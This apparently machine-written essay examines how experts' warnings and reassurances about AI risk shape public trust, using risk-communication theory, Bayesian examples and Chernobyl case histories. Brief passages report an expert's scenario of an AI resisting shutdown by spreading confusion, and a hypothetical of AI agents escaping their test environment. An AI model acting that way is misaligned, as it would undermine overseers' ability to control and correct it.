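# How Expert Reassurance and Alarm Shape Public Trust in the Governance of AI Risk

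## What reassurance, alarm and trust mean in the debate about AI risk

Public trust in the governance of AI risk is ordinary people's confidence in the companies, agencies and scientists who assess and try to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. Very few people can examine an advanced AI system themselves, so most learn about its dangers from experts, who disagree. Some warn that AI may cause human extinction, some call that fantasy, and some think the danger is real but manageable. Psychologists and political scientists study how such statements affect people's sense of danger, their trust in the speakers and in those in charge, and their views on regulation.

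In the autumn of 2026, the public heard two experts contradict each other about whether AI could take over the world. In November, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant a world in which AI systems are in control and anyone who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In October, the computer scientist Yann LeCun had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as science fiction in Seoul, arguing that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly, and that with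 proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets.

LeCun's remark about cleverness concerns today's systems and Christiano's warning concerns the next three years, so they could both be right. They do disagree about whether progress will stay gradual. A layperson can work out this much by reading carefully, but she lacks the knowledge to settle the disagreement, so she judges the speakers instead.

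Both men have expert credentials. Christiano devised a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Both also hold positions relevant to their claims. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, though he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. LeCun runs a company, AMI Labs, which is working on the entirely new kind of AI that he argued in Seoul robots will need, so his low opinion of present models is also a reason to invest in his company. The way a journalist introduces a speaker may also affect trust. Christiano is both a former OpenAI researcher, as Field describes him,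 and an OpenAI board member, as Constantin's headline describes him, but only the second description presents him as an insider.

### The terms

A *reassurance* is a statement meant to lower the audience's estimate of a danger or to show that the danger is under control. An *alarm* is a statement meant to raise that estimate, whether or not the facts justify it. Both definitions depend on the speaker's intent, so one person can do both in a single article. For example, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030 and also said that AI is already causing harm.

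*Perceived risk* is how likely or how severe people say they think a harm is. Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still rate it as bad as anything could be, and a single number for her "concern" would hide that difference. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people, showing randomly chosen groups different news headlines about AI and comparing their answers. After the first experiment, they realised that their main question might have mixed up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so they added separate questions about each.

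*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) distinguishes baseline trust from marginal trust. *Baseline trust* is the general level of trust in a person or institution before any new information. *Marginal trust* is the change in trust that one new event or statement causes. In the paper's example, you are going for a walk in April under an uncertain sky, and the radio forecaster gives a 5% chance of rain. Whether you leave your umbrella at home depends on your baseline trust, which is how far you trust forecasters in general. If she predicted a dry day last time and you got soaked, you will trust this forecast less, and that drop is marginal trust. Her earlier mistake was a *miss*, a judgment that a situation is safe when it is dangerous. If she had predicted a storm that never came, it would have been a *false alarm*, a judgment that a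 situation is dangerous when it is safe.

*Policy support* is stated approval of a rule or measure. A person can support a measure in this sense without voting for it or doing anything else about it.

A warning could raise both people's fear of a risk and their trust in those who manage it. In one of their experiments, Eiser and White described a nuclear plant whose managers had stopped operations and warned the neighbours of an incident, when the only fault was in the warning system. Participants said this would make them trust the managers more. The experiment measured only trust, but a neighbour might also have become more frightened of the plant.

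Trust is more complicated with AI because the person who speaks about a danger is often not the one who manages it. Someone who hears Christiano might fear AI more, trust Christiano more and OpenAI less, and be no more supportive of a new law. A report that "trust rose" or "trust fell" therefore means little unless we know whose trustworthiness people were judging.

### Three meanings of "backfire"

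When people complain that a reassurance has backfired, they may have any of three things in mind. The examples below are imaginary.

- Perceived risk rises at once: a company announces that its new chatbot cannot help anyone make nerve gas, and customers who had never thought of nerve gas start to worry about it.
- Trust falls at once: the head of a chip company puts the chance of disaster at zero, and a listener who remembers what he sells trusts him less, though her view of the danger has not changed.
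- Trust falls later: a company promises that its AI agents cannot get out of their test environment, the public believes it, and half a year afterwards some agents get out.

Immediate and delayed effects on trust require different evidence. Researchers who question people a few minutes after showing them a message can detect an immediate rise in fear or loss of trust. To detect a delayed loss, they have to question people again after an event has contradicted the message. A reassurance may calm its audience and leave trust intact at first, but lead to a larger loss of trust if events later contradict it.

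### Who speaks, and what they stand to gain

Mass public warning about AI began in earnest on 30 May 2023, when several hundred scientists, executives and other public figures signed a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta, where LeCun then worked, did not sign. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion.

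Oddly, that list includes the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are *developers*, meaning they build the most capable AI models, so their executives were warning the public about their own product. Critics have interpreted these warnings differently. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who emphasizes the harms AI is doing now, says in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that the executives are marketing their systems as all-powerful while lobbying to police themselves. She calls the result regulatory capture, which means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to bind it. LeCun thinks the same warnings frighten the public and hurt the industry. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly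 imagine". Both could be right if the companies meant to advertise and did it badly. A simpler possibility is that the executives believe what they say, though listeners cannot tell from the words alone whether they do.

The developers' safety staff know things that outsiders do not, and they depend on the companies for their pay and often for shares. Some have resigned so that they could speak, including Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026. Marcus sensibly argued that Coxon, after about three years inside two developers, could say what colleagues there believe, but that some of his claims about the future were speculation outside his expertise. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, was harsher in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026). He said that young people who resign know they will attract attention, and that those who say they are giving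 up money already have their stock options.

Academic scientists, including Jordan, disagree about AI risk. Hinton says nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control, while Jordan regards "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term. University researchers usually have a smaller financial stake in the debate than executives do, but they also have reputations, research programmes and sometimes their own companies at stake.

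Gebru and Marcus are among the critics who stress present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and unreliable products. They offer reassurance about extinction but raise the alarm about nearly every other AI risk. The harms they stress may get less attention if the public thinks mainly about extinction, so they have a stake in the outcome of the debate, though this does not make them wrong.

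Industry advocates have the most obvious stake in the debate. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030 and argued for relying on existing laws rather than new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models. Huang also questioned the motives of AI leaders who spread doomsday stories, saying they must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He has since resigned and has said he would be honoured to return (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored' to return as CEO*).

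Officials want the economic growth expected from AI, but they do not want to be blamed if something goes wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction in the same week that the European Union called for global rules. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took parts of both positions. According to Stan (2026) in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, he criticised alarmists, insisted that AI companies are responsible for their own risks, and announced that the United States would propose to China a system for warning of AI incidents.

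These groups overlap. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) describes a career that spans most of them. Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI, then headed AI safety at a US government institute, and now runs a research nonprofit while sitting on OpenAI's board. Classifying him as a "developer" or an "independent scientist" already involves a judgment about how far to trust him.

### Governance, and trust that is deserved

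The governance of AI risk covers several different arrangements. Developers write their own safety policies, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. Public testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine the companies' models from outside. Regulators can investigate and penalise. The law also applies, including rules on who pays for damage. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent told the companies that government would not serve as their "liability shield". A person may reasonably trust the testers and distrust the company policies, or support strict liability and oppose a new agency, so "Do you trust AI governance?" combines several questions into one.

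Trust is good only when it is deserved, so a message that raises trust has not necessarily succeeded. Eiser and White summarise earlier research as finding that people trust those who seem to know the subject, to care about public safety and to be open about what they do. Those are good reasons for trust when the person has these qualities, but a capable press office can create the appearance of all three. If a company's containment is weak, persuading the public to rely on it does harm, and the company would do better to admit the weakness even though this would reduce trust in it somewhat. Eiser and White also cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill to support the view that scepticism is healthy in societies where people must cooperate but can also exploit one another.

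Distrust also has drawbacks. In Toronto, Christiano described a government trying to shut down a dangerous AI system while the system spreads confusion about what is happening. He said a person on the street could not tell whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or company abusing it (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). People who distrusted all officials would struggle to work out what was happening, even if the officials were telling the truth.

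The same caution applies to fear, because whether calming people helps or harms them depends on how large the danger is. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI range from zero to one in ten within a year, though they describe somewhat different events over different periods. An experiment can show whether a message made people more or less afraid, but not whether they ended up with the right amount of fear.

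### How far older hazards can serve as a guide

Much of what researchers know about reassurance and alarm comes from nuclear power, vaccines and chemicals. This research is useful for AI because in those cases too, people faced a danger that they could not inspect, that others controlled, and that experts described in numbers they could not check. Researchers have had decades to study how people responded. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk also used nuclear war and pandemics as comparisons.

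The comparison between AI and older hazards is weak in two places. First, the older hazards have a record. Eiser and colleagues had already surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they went back to the same people afterwards to see how far their attitudes had moved. AI has had incidents but no catastrophe, so researchers cannot make such a before-and-after comparison, or check a claim of 10% or of zero against a tally of past disasters. Second, the warnings come from different people. In the usual dispute over a power station or a chemical works, the company says that the plant is safe and outsiders say that it is not. Eiser and White expect people to suspect a firm of bias towards whatever earns it money, which fits a firm that reassures. When an AI developer says that its own technology could kill everyone, it is not obvious which bias people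 will suspect, so their response to a chemical company's reassurance is a poor guide. Some will believe the warning more because it seems to go against the developer's interest, and others will hear a boast about how powerful the product is.

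## Theories of how a warning or a reassurance changes trust

A listener who believes a developer's warning and a listener who takes it for a boast may disagree only about how often a developer would say this if its product were safe. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) shows how to quantify that disagreement with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. How much a statement should change a listener's belief depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the chance that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true divided by the chance that she would make it if the claim were false. The statement supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and should change nothing if the ratio is 1.

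### What a rational listener would conclude

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous and the public cannot tell which. Someone who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one system is dangerous at 20%. An independent scientist warns about 80% of the dangerous systems and 20% of the safe ones, which makes 160 correct warnings and 160 false alarms. Half of the warnings are correct, so a listener who hears one should raise their estimate from 20% to 50%. The table repeats the calculation for other speakers. All the numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real rates.

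| Statement | In the 200 dangerous cases | In the 800 safe cases | Belief in danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent scientist warns | 80% (160) | 20% (160) | 50% |
| A developer that gains from attention warns | 80% (160) | 60% (480) | 25% |
| A developer for whom warning is costly warns | 40% (80) | 5% (40) | 67% |
| A company that nearly always denies danger denies it | 90% (180) | 95% (760) | 19% |
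| A company that issues denials mainly when something is wrong denies danger | 50% (100) | 10% (80) | 56% |

The developer that loses by issuing a warning keeps quiet about most dangers, so the public could not rely on it to raise the alarm. But its rare warnings are the most persuasive in the table. The developer that gains from attention warns about as many dangers as the scientist does, but it also warns about so many safe systems that people learn little from its warnings.

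Reassurance works the same way. If a company nearly always denies danger, whatever the facts, its denial lowers a listener's estimate of the danger only from 20% to about 19%. Its silence would be more informative. It issues no denial in 20 dangerous cases and 40 safe ones, so a listener who notices the missing denial should put the danger at 33%. If companies deny a danger mainly when something has gone wrong, a denial raises perceived risk at once, to about 56%. That response is reasonable, even if the company believes what it says.

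In practice, people rarely know which kind of developer they are listening to. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to benefit from attention or to be harmed by giving a warning. A warning should then raise her estimate of the chance of danger to 32%. It should also make her more suspicious of the developer. Attention-seeking developers warn in 640 cases out of 1,000 and reluctant ones in only 120, so her estimate of the chance that this developer wants attention should rise from 50% to 84%.

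Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give a general account of this kind of doubt. A listener with a degree of trust τ, between 0 and 1, reasons as if the message came with probability τ from the process she has heard described and with probability 1 − τ from some other process. An unusual message can make her wonder about its origin. In their example, a work acquaintance emails to ask for money, which is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam.

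### Why trust may be easier to lose than to gain

Real listeners may not weigh good and bad news evenly. The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the *asymmetry principle*, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, gave four reasons for it:

- People notice bad events more easily. An accident happens at a definite time and place, but nobody can say how many good events a day of safe operation contains.
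- When people do notice both, the bad event has more influence on their judgment.
- People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news.
- Distrust feeds on itself. People who distrust an institution avoid the contact with it that might change their minds, and they interpret what it does next in the light of their suspicion.

Slovic saw conflict over risk as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that destroy trust. He did not blame public ignorance or irrationality.

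Part of the asymmetry comes from sound reasoning. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a seller that reports on the quality of its own product. When the product is good, honest and dishonest sellers give the same report, so customers learn about a seller's honesty only when the product is bad. By the same logic, if a developer's models have done no harm for three years and it has consistently said so, the public still hasn't seen what it would say if one did cause harm.

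The same model also suggests that trust can be too high. Customers catch only some of a seller's lies, so its reputation settles above its true rate of honesty. For example, a company might lie in two bad periods out of four and get caught once. The public would then know of two honest reports and one lie, and would think the company was honest two times in three, when the true figure is one in two. This trust lasts until more of the lies come out, which is one way a reassurance can backfire.

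Slovic's point that distrust reinforces itself can also hold without prejudice. Noor and Yang show that limited trust alone can produce a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Suppose an official is equally likely to be honest, saying "safe" only when it is true, or a mouthpiece who always says "safe". On hearing "safe", a listener who had put the danger at 20% should raise her suspicion that he is a mouthpiece from 50% to 56%, while a listener who had put it at 80% should raise hers from 50% to 83%. The official therefore loses more trust with the more worried listener, whom he most needs to calm.

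The asymmetry principle implies that news of a lapse will lower trust more than equally important good news will raise it. Eiser and White accept that bad news often counts for more, but doubt that it always does. If people favour news that fits their beliefs, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse for an industry they already like. Eiser and White also expected information about a policy to count for more than information about a single event, because a policy covers many occasions. On that view, a developer would gain more trust by adopting a binding rule to test every model than by announcing that one model passed a test.

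### Judging experts by the kind of mistake they make

Slovic's principle concerns bad news in general, while Eiser and White distinguish between kinds of error. They borrow from signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments where people sat in a dark room and said whether a faint light had come on. Nerve cells sometimes fire at random, so people can see a flash that wasn't there or miss one that was. Similarly, an expert judging a hazard can detect a real danger, miss one, raise a false alarm, or correctly conclude that there is no danger.

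| | Expert says "dangerous" | Expert says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is real** | Hit | Miss |
| **There is no danger** | False alarm | All clear |

Two experts may make equally many mistakes and still differ, because one leans towards "dangerous" and the other towards "safe". Signal detection theorists call this leaning *response bias* and distinguish it from the ability to tell danger from safety. Response bias depends on what each error would cost the person judging, so it gives observers a clue to her motives. A patient may forgive a doctor who mistakes a harmless growth for cancer more readily than one who overlooks a cancer. Eiser and White add a further quality, which is whether the expert is open about what happened. They make three predictions about marginal trust:

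- Correct judgments (hits and all clears) do more for trust than errors do.
- Judgments of danger (hits and false alarms) do more for trust than judgments of safety.
- Openness does more for trust than secrecy, whatever the outcome.

Together, the predictions about accuracy and caution imply that trust should be highest after a hit and lowest after a miss. Whether a false alarm is better for trust than an all clear depends on whether people value caution or accuracy more. A false alarm can even raise trust, as with the nuclear plant's faulty warning system. Eiser and White's early tests supported the predictions about caution and openness but not the one about accuracy.

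Eiser and White expect people to forgive false alarms in some situations but not others. People may not forgive a police officer who shoots an innocent man he mistook for a suicide bomber, though this is also a false alarm. Tolerance should depend on whom the mistake harms, which varies with AI. The developer bears most of the loss if it delays a model for a month over a fault that turns out to be harmless, but patients bear most of it if a government bans a useful medical system because of a mistaken warning.

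### Hazard, outrage and the failure of facts

Peter Sandman, a consultant who advised companies and agencies on dealing with angry communities, thought that people in a dispute about risk are often upset about something other than the size of the danger. He set out the idea briefly in EPA Journal's *Risk Communication* (1987) and at length in *Responding to Community Outrage* (Sandman, 1993), where he put it as a formula:

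Risk = Hazard + Outrage

*Hazard* is what technical experts usually mean by risk, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. *Outrage* is everything else that makes a risk hard to accept. For instance, the risk may be imposed, unfamiliar, unfair or controlled by other people, or those people may not answer questions. Sandman compares a skiing holiday with being dragged out of bed, strapped to skis and pushed down the same mountain, which would be an assault.

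According to Sandman, outraged people overestimate a hazard because they are outraged, so correcting their estimate does not address the outrage. Suppose a company plans an incinerator in secret and ignores a neighbour's phone calls. She is angry about the secrecy, but she can legally object only on health grounds, so she argues about health and eventually believes her own arguments. If the company then offers health monitoring but does nothing about the secrecy, she stays angry.

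Sandman also imagines a scientist who persuades an audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant. When asked which the government should regulate, the audience still chooses dioxin. Sandman concludes that the mistaken belief about hazard was not the problem. The thought experiment does not establish this, because people have other reasons to regulate dioxin first. Nobody wants to eat dioxin, and broccoli is good for them in other ways.

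Sandman's theory can still be tested. It implies that a developer who publishes reassuring test results will calm few people who are already angry, and that one who admits a fault or gives the public a say will calm more, even if the hazard stays the same. Gruetzmacher (2024), in *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*, proposes multiplying hazard and outrage instead of adding them. If they are added, lowering someone's estimate of the hazard reduces her perceived risk by the same amount whether she is calm or furious. If they are multiplied, it reduces perceived risk most among the furious, provided that they accept the new estimate. Sandman claims that they usually will not, so an experimenter would need to measure what people believe about the hazard separately from how worried they are.

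Sandman wrote his book for officials facing a small hazard and an angry public, and he warned that it would be little use to anyone trying to alert the public to a serious hazard. Experts disagree about whether the hazard from AI is small or serious, so a company that treats public fear as outrage to soothe is assuming that the hazard is small.

*Seesaw your way through ambivalence* (Sandman, CIDRAP Business Source, 2007) describes a more direct way for reassurance to fail. People who are torn between two views tend to lean towards whichever one the speaker neglects, as if balancing a seesaw. An overconfident reassurance therefore frightens them and makes them distrust the speaker, while a shrill warning makes them contemptuous. People with no opinion tend to accept what they hear, and people with one firm opinion keep it. Sandman advises officials to give reassuring facts while sounding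 a little worried themselves. The denial that raised belief to 56% had that effect because of what listeners knew about when companies issue denials. In Sandman's account, the effect comes from the speaker's manner, so researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the tone and keeping the facts the same.

### Why fear needs a remedy

A warning can also frighten people without persuading them. A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. By the early 1990s, researchers had found that fear appeals sometimes worked and sometimes had the opposite effect. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model to explain this in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*.

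In the model, as Witte (1995) describes it in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, the listener first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial, she stops there. If it seems serious, she judges whether the remedy works and whether she could carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will try to control the danger by putting it on. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help will try to control her fear instead, by not thinking about the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the speaker is manipulating her. People react more strongly the larger the threat seems, and their faith in the remedy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

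Witte calls the point at which the threat starts to outweigh the remedy the *critical point*. If people think a remedy is moderately good, more fear should persuade them up to that point and then put them off. Any serious threat should put them off if they think the remedy is useless. Researchers need to vary both threat and remedy to test this, because a study that varies only fear could find that it persuades people or puts them off, depending on how good they think the remedy is.

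The model also explains how a reassurance can fail. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities told the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites an opinion poll near two French nuclear sites, in which 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. The authorities had tried to make the threat seem smaller without saying what would protect people in an accident, so they gave those who did not believe them no other reassurance.

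*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) applies the distinction between threat and remedy to warnings on chatbots that answer health questions. The distinction fits well here because a user who learns that a chatbot may be wrong can ask a doctor. But nobody can protect herself against extinction by being careful. The remedy would have to be political, so it matters whether people think a law or treaty would work and whether they think they could help bring it about. Witte classifies angry protest by people living beside a reactor as a way of controlling fear. That classification is doubtful for AI, because protest may be a sensible attempt to control the danger when the only remedy is political.

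### How likely must a catastrophe be before we take it seriously?

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be before we should take a warning of it seriously. He was criticising a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms, and he thinks we can attend to both.

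Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which error would do more harm. Emergency departments accept many false alarms about heart attacks to avoid sending home a patient who is having one. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will be acquitted to avoid convicting innocent people. Wrongly dismissing a threat to humanity would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so Price puts the heavier burden on those who dismiss it, even when they are experts.

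In the simplest version of this reasoning, a precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. The threshold is 1% if the loss is 100 times the cost, and 0.01% if it is 10,000 times the cost. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a guide. He estimates about one serious accident per 10 million flights and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species.

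One objection, known as *Pascal's mugging*, is that the bar falls towards zero as L grows, so anyone could stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that we should consider the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This answers non-experts who invent catastrophes, but seems weaker where experts disagree, as Price admits they do. Even then, weighting the experts' estimates supports his argument. Someone who is 90% confident in the experts who put the risk at zero, and 10% in those who put it at one in ten, arrives at a risk of 1%. That is 100,000 times Price's aviation figure, though comparing a flight with a forecast about AI may not be very informative.

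Price's argument is more convincing as a case for investigating the danger than for stopping AI development. Investigating takes few resources, so the bar for it is very low. Halting AI could mean giving up medical advances and much else, which makes C larger and raises the bar. Price moves from the risk we should take seriously to the risk we should accept, but he doesn't estimate how much we would give up by halting.

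A low bar for warnings also makes repeated false alarms inevitable. Eiser and White, who had tested only single events, note that people may forgive one false alarm but not several in a row, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf. In the updating example, suppose the independent scientist becomes so cautious that she warns in 99% of dangerous cases and 90% of safe ones. She will miss almost no dangerous cases, but her warnings will now raise a listener's belief in danger only from 20% to about 22%. She could avoid some of this by grading her warnings, so that listeners can tell "this needs checking" from "shut it down".

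It is also hard to tell what counts as a false alarm about AI catastrophe. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of disaster each year expects a 90% chance of a quiet year. Suppose a listener initially thinks that she and a rival who says 0.1% are equally likely to be right. After five quiet years, the listener should still give her a 37% chance of being right, but the public may lose patience much sooner. A warning that leads a developer to repair a dangerous fault will also look like a false alarm to anyone who does not hear about the repair. A correct warning of extinction could not increase trust in the forecaster, because nobody would survive.

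### What the theories predict for AI

| Theory | A warning about AI | A reassurance about AI | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational updating | Raises perceived risk most when warning costs the speaker something; can lower trust in a developer that seems to want attention | Does little if the company always reassures; raises perceived risk at once if companies mainly deny real problems | People respond in the same way whatever they think of the speaker's motives |
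| Asymmetry principle | People believe it more readily than a reassurance | Builds trust slowly, and one incident that contradicts it can destroy that trust | Good news raises trust as much as equally weighty bad news lowers it |
| Signal detection | An open false alarm costs little trust and may increase it; several in a row may not be forgiven | Costs the most trust if it proves wrong, especially if the company hid the danger | People punish false alarms as severely as misses |
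| Hazard plus outrage | Alarms people most when they feel that others have forced AI on them | Calms few angry people if it offers only facts; works better with an apology or a share in decisions | Facts alone calm angry people |
| Seesaw | Makes ambivalent people dismissive if it is shrill | Frightens ambivalent people and lowers their trust at once if it is overconfident | Tone makes no difference when the facts are the same |
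| Threat and remedy | Increases policy support if people believe the policy would work; otherwise leads to avoidance, denial or resentment | Fails with frightened people unless it tells them what would protect them | Fear increases support equally with and without a believable remedy |
| Big bang, low bar (how people ought to respond) | Deserves investigation even if the danger is improbable | Needs much stronger evidence than a warning does | No experiment could refute it, but it would fail as advice if the precautions cost more than the expected loss |

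## Case histories from nuclear, vaccine and chemical hazards

Officials often have to tell the public how dangerous a nuclear accident, new virus or chemical spill is before they know themselves. Histories of such episodes provide a rough check on the theories, because researchers can compare what officials said with what they knew and with what happened next. Trust is harder to study because researchers rarely measure it before a disaster. Most case histories describe the public's anger afterwards, but readers have to guess how much people trusted officials beforehand.

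### Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. A week later, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the explosion onto the hills of Britain. The government assured people that there was no risk to health. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), the Ministry of Agriculture found on 13 May that lamb from the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales, and said that the ban would last three weeks. On 24 July the government extended it indefinitely. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms and a fifth of the country's sheep, and the last of them ended in 2012.

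The promise of three weeks was based on the rate at which lambs excrete caesium. A lamb loses half of its caesium every 12 days, so three weeks on clean grass would bring it from 1,500 becquerels per kilogram down to about 450. But the grass did not stay clean, because caesium stays mobile in the hills' acid, peaty soil and passes back into the grass and the sheep. The scientists had studied lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The dates were arguably a clue to the mistake, because more than five weeks passed between the first bad sample and the ban. Lambs should have cleared most of their caesium in that time if the theory was right, although some flocks may have started from much higher levels.

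In *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne describes interviews with the farmers. Some had followed official advice to keep their lambs until the contamination fell, but it did not fall, and they lost compensation because they had not sold within the prescribed period. Officials also suggested keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, though hill farmers knew the valley had very little grass and the flock would soon eat it all. When scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether the mineral bentonite would bind the caesium, farmers warned that fell sheep lose condition when fenced in and that this would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had described.

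The farmers' distrust spread to a claim for which the scientists had better evidence. The worst-affected part of Cumbria lay close to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site where a reactor fire had released radioactivity in 1957. The authorities had kept much about the fire secret. Scientists attributed the new contamination to Chernobyl because its ratio of two forms of caesium matched fresh fuel. Many farmers did not believe them. When Wynne's team asked why, the farmers talked about 1957, and the researchers took a while to realise that this was the answer. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, though they had judged the claim mainly by the record of the people making it.

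In signal detection terms, the scientists had missed a danger and then failed to admit their mistake. Eiser and White expect this combination to reduce trust the most. Wynne's evidence fits that prediction but cannot confirm it, because he interviewed the farmers after the mistakes and had no earlier measurement to compare with their answers. He thinks Chernobyl led them to voice doubts about Sellafield that they had long kept to themselves. That is plausible, but people who have just been let down may also remember having had more doubts than they did. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Woolly thinking in the field*) made a similar complaint about a book of studies modelled on Wynne's, saying that researchers who interview people after a local environmental problem has arisen can expect to find them suspicious of experts.

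Nisbet describes some scientists who did win the farmers' trust. They came from the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, a nearby laboratory, stayed on farms for days at a time, and talked openly about what they did not know, even though this revealed how uncertain the science was. Farmers also came to trust local officials and helped the teams that measured their sheep, but they remained deeply mistrustful of central government. Candour was not the only thing that set the institute's scientists apart, since they also lived in the area and did not impose the restrictions. Nisbet took part in later talks with the farmers about alternatives, so hers is partly an insider's account. Still, it is evidence against the idea that experts who admit uncertainty must lose authority.

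### How far Chernobyl changed people's minds

Eiser, Spears and Webley surveyed people before and after the accident, so they had the baseline that Wynne lacked. Respondents became more opposed to an existing nuclear plant about 16 km away and to building new ones anywhere in the country. Eiser and White describe the shift as reliable but modest, and say that people's attitudes before the accident still predicted their later attitudes very well.

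National polls suggest a larger change. Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that 34% of people in the United Kingdom favoured more nuclear power in March 1986 and 18% in May, while the share who wanted no new stations, or wanted existing ones closed, rose from 53% to 75%. The two findings are compatible, because a small movement on an attitude scale can carry many people from one side of a yes-or-no question to the other if they started near the middle. People living near a nuclear plant may also have had firmer views than most. Renn suggests that committing to an opinion works like an inoculation against later bad news. He points out that opinion changed dramatically in Greece, where many people had been undecided, although the country received less fallout than some of its neighbours.

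Fear can also rise on one measure and fall on another. For *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) surveyed 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh just before the Chernobyl accident and 19 from the same programme a month after it. On seven-point scales, average dread of nuclear power rose from 5.4 to 5.8, while the average rating of how certain an accident was to be fatal fell from 5.5 to 4.8, perhaps because reporters had documented few deaths by then. The two groups were small and made up of different people, and only the rise in dread came close to statistical significance.

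None of these surveys shows how reassurance affected trust. Renn's comparison of European governments is more useful here because they were all responding to the same radioactive cloud. In Germany, where regions gave conflicting advice and Hesse banned milk that was legal in Bavaria, around 60% of people still found the federal government at least partly trustworthy. In France and Italy, which released less information, at least 70% distrusted their governments. Trust had already been low in those two countries, so Renn says only that secrecy may have lowered it further. The German responses are also relevant to how people react when experts disagree in public. Almost a third trusted both pro-nuclear and anti-nuclear sources, a quarter trusted only the anti-nuclear ones, a fifth trusted only the pro-nuclear ones, and 15% trusted neither.

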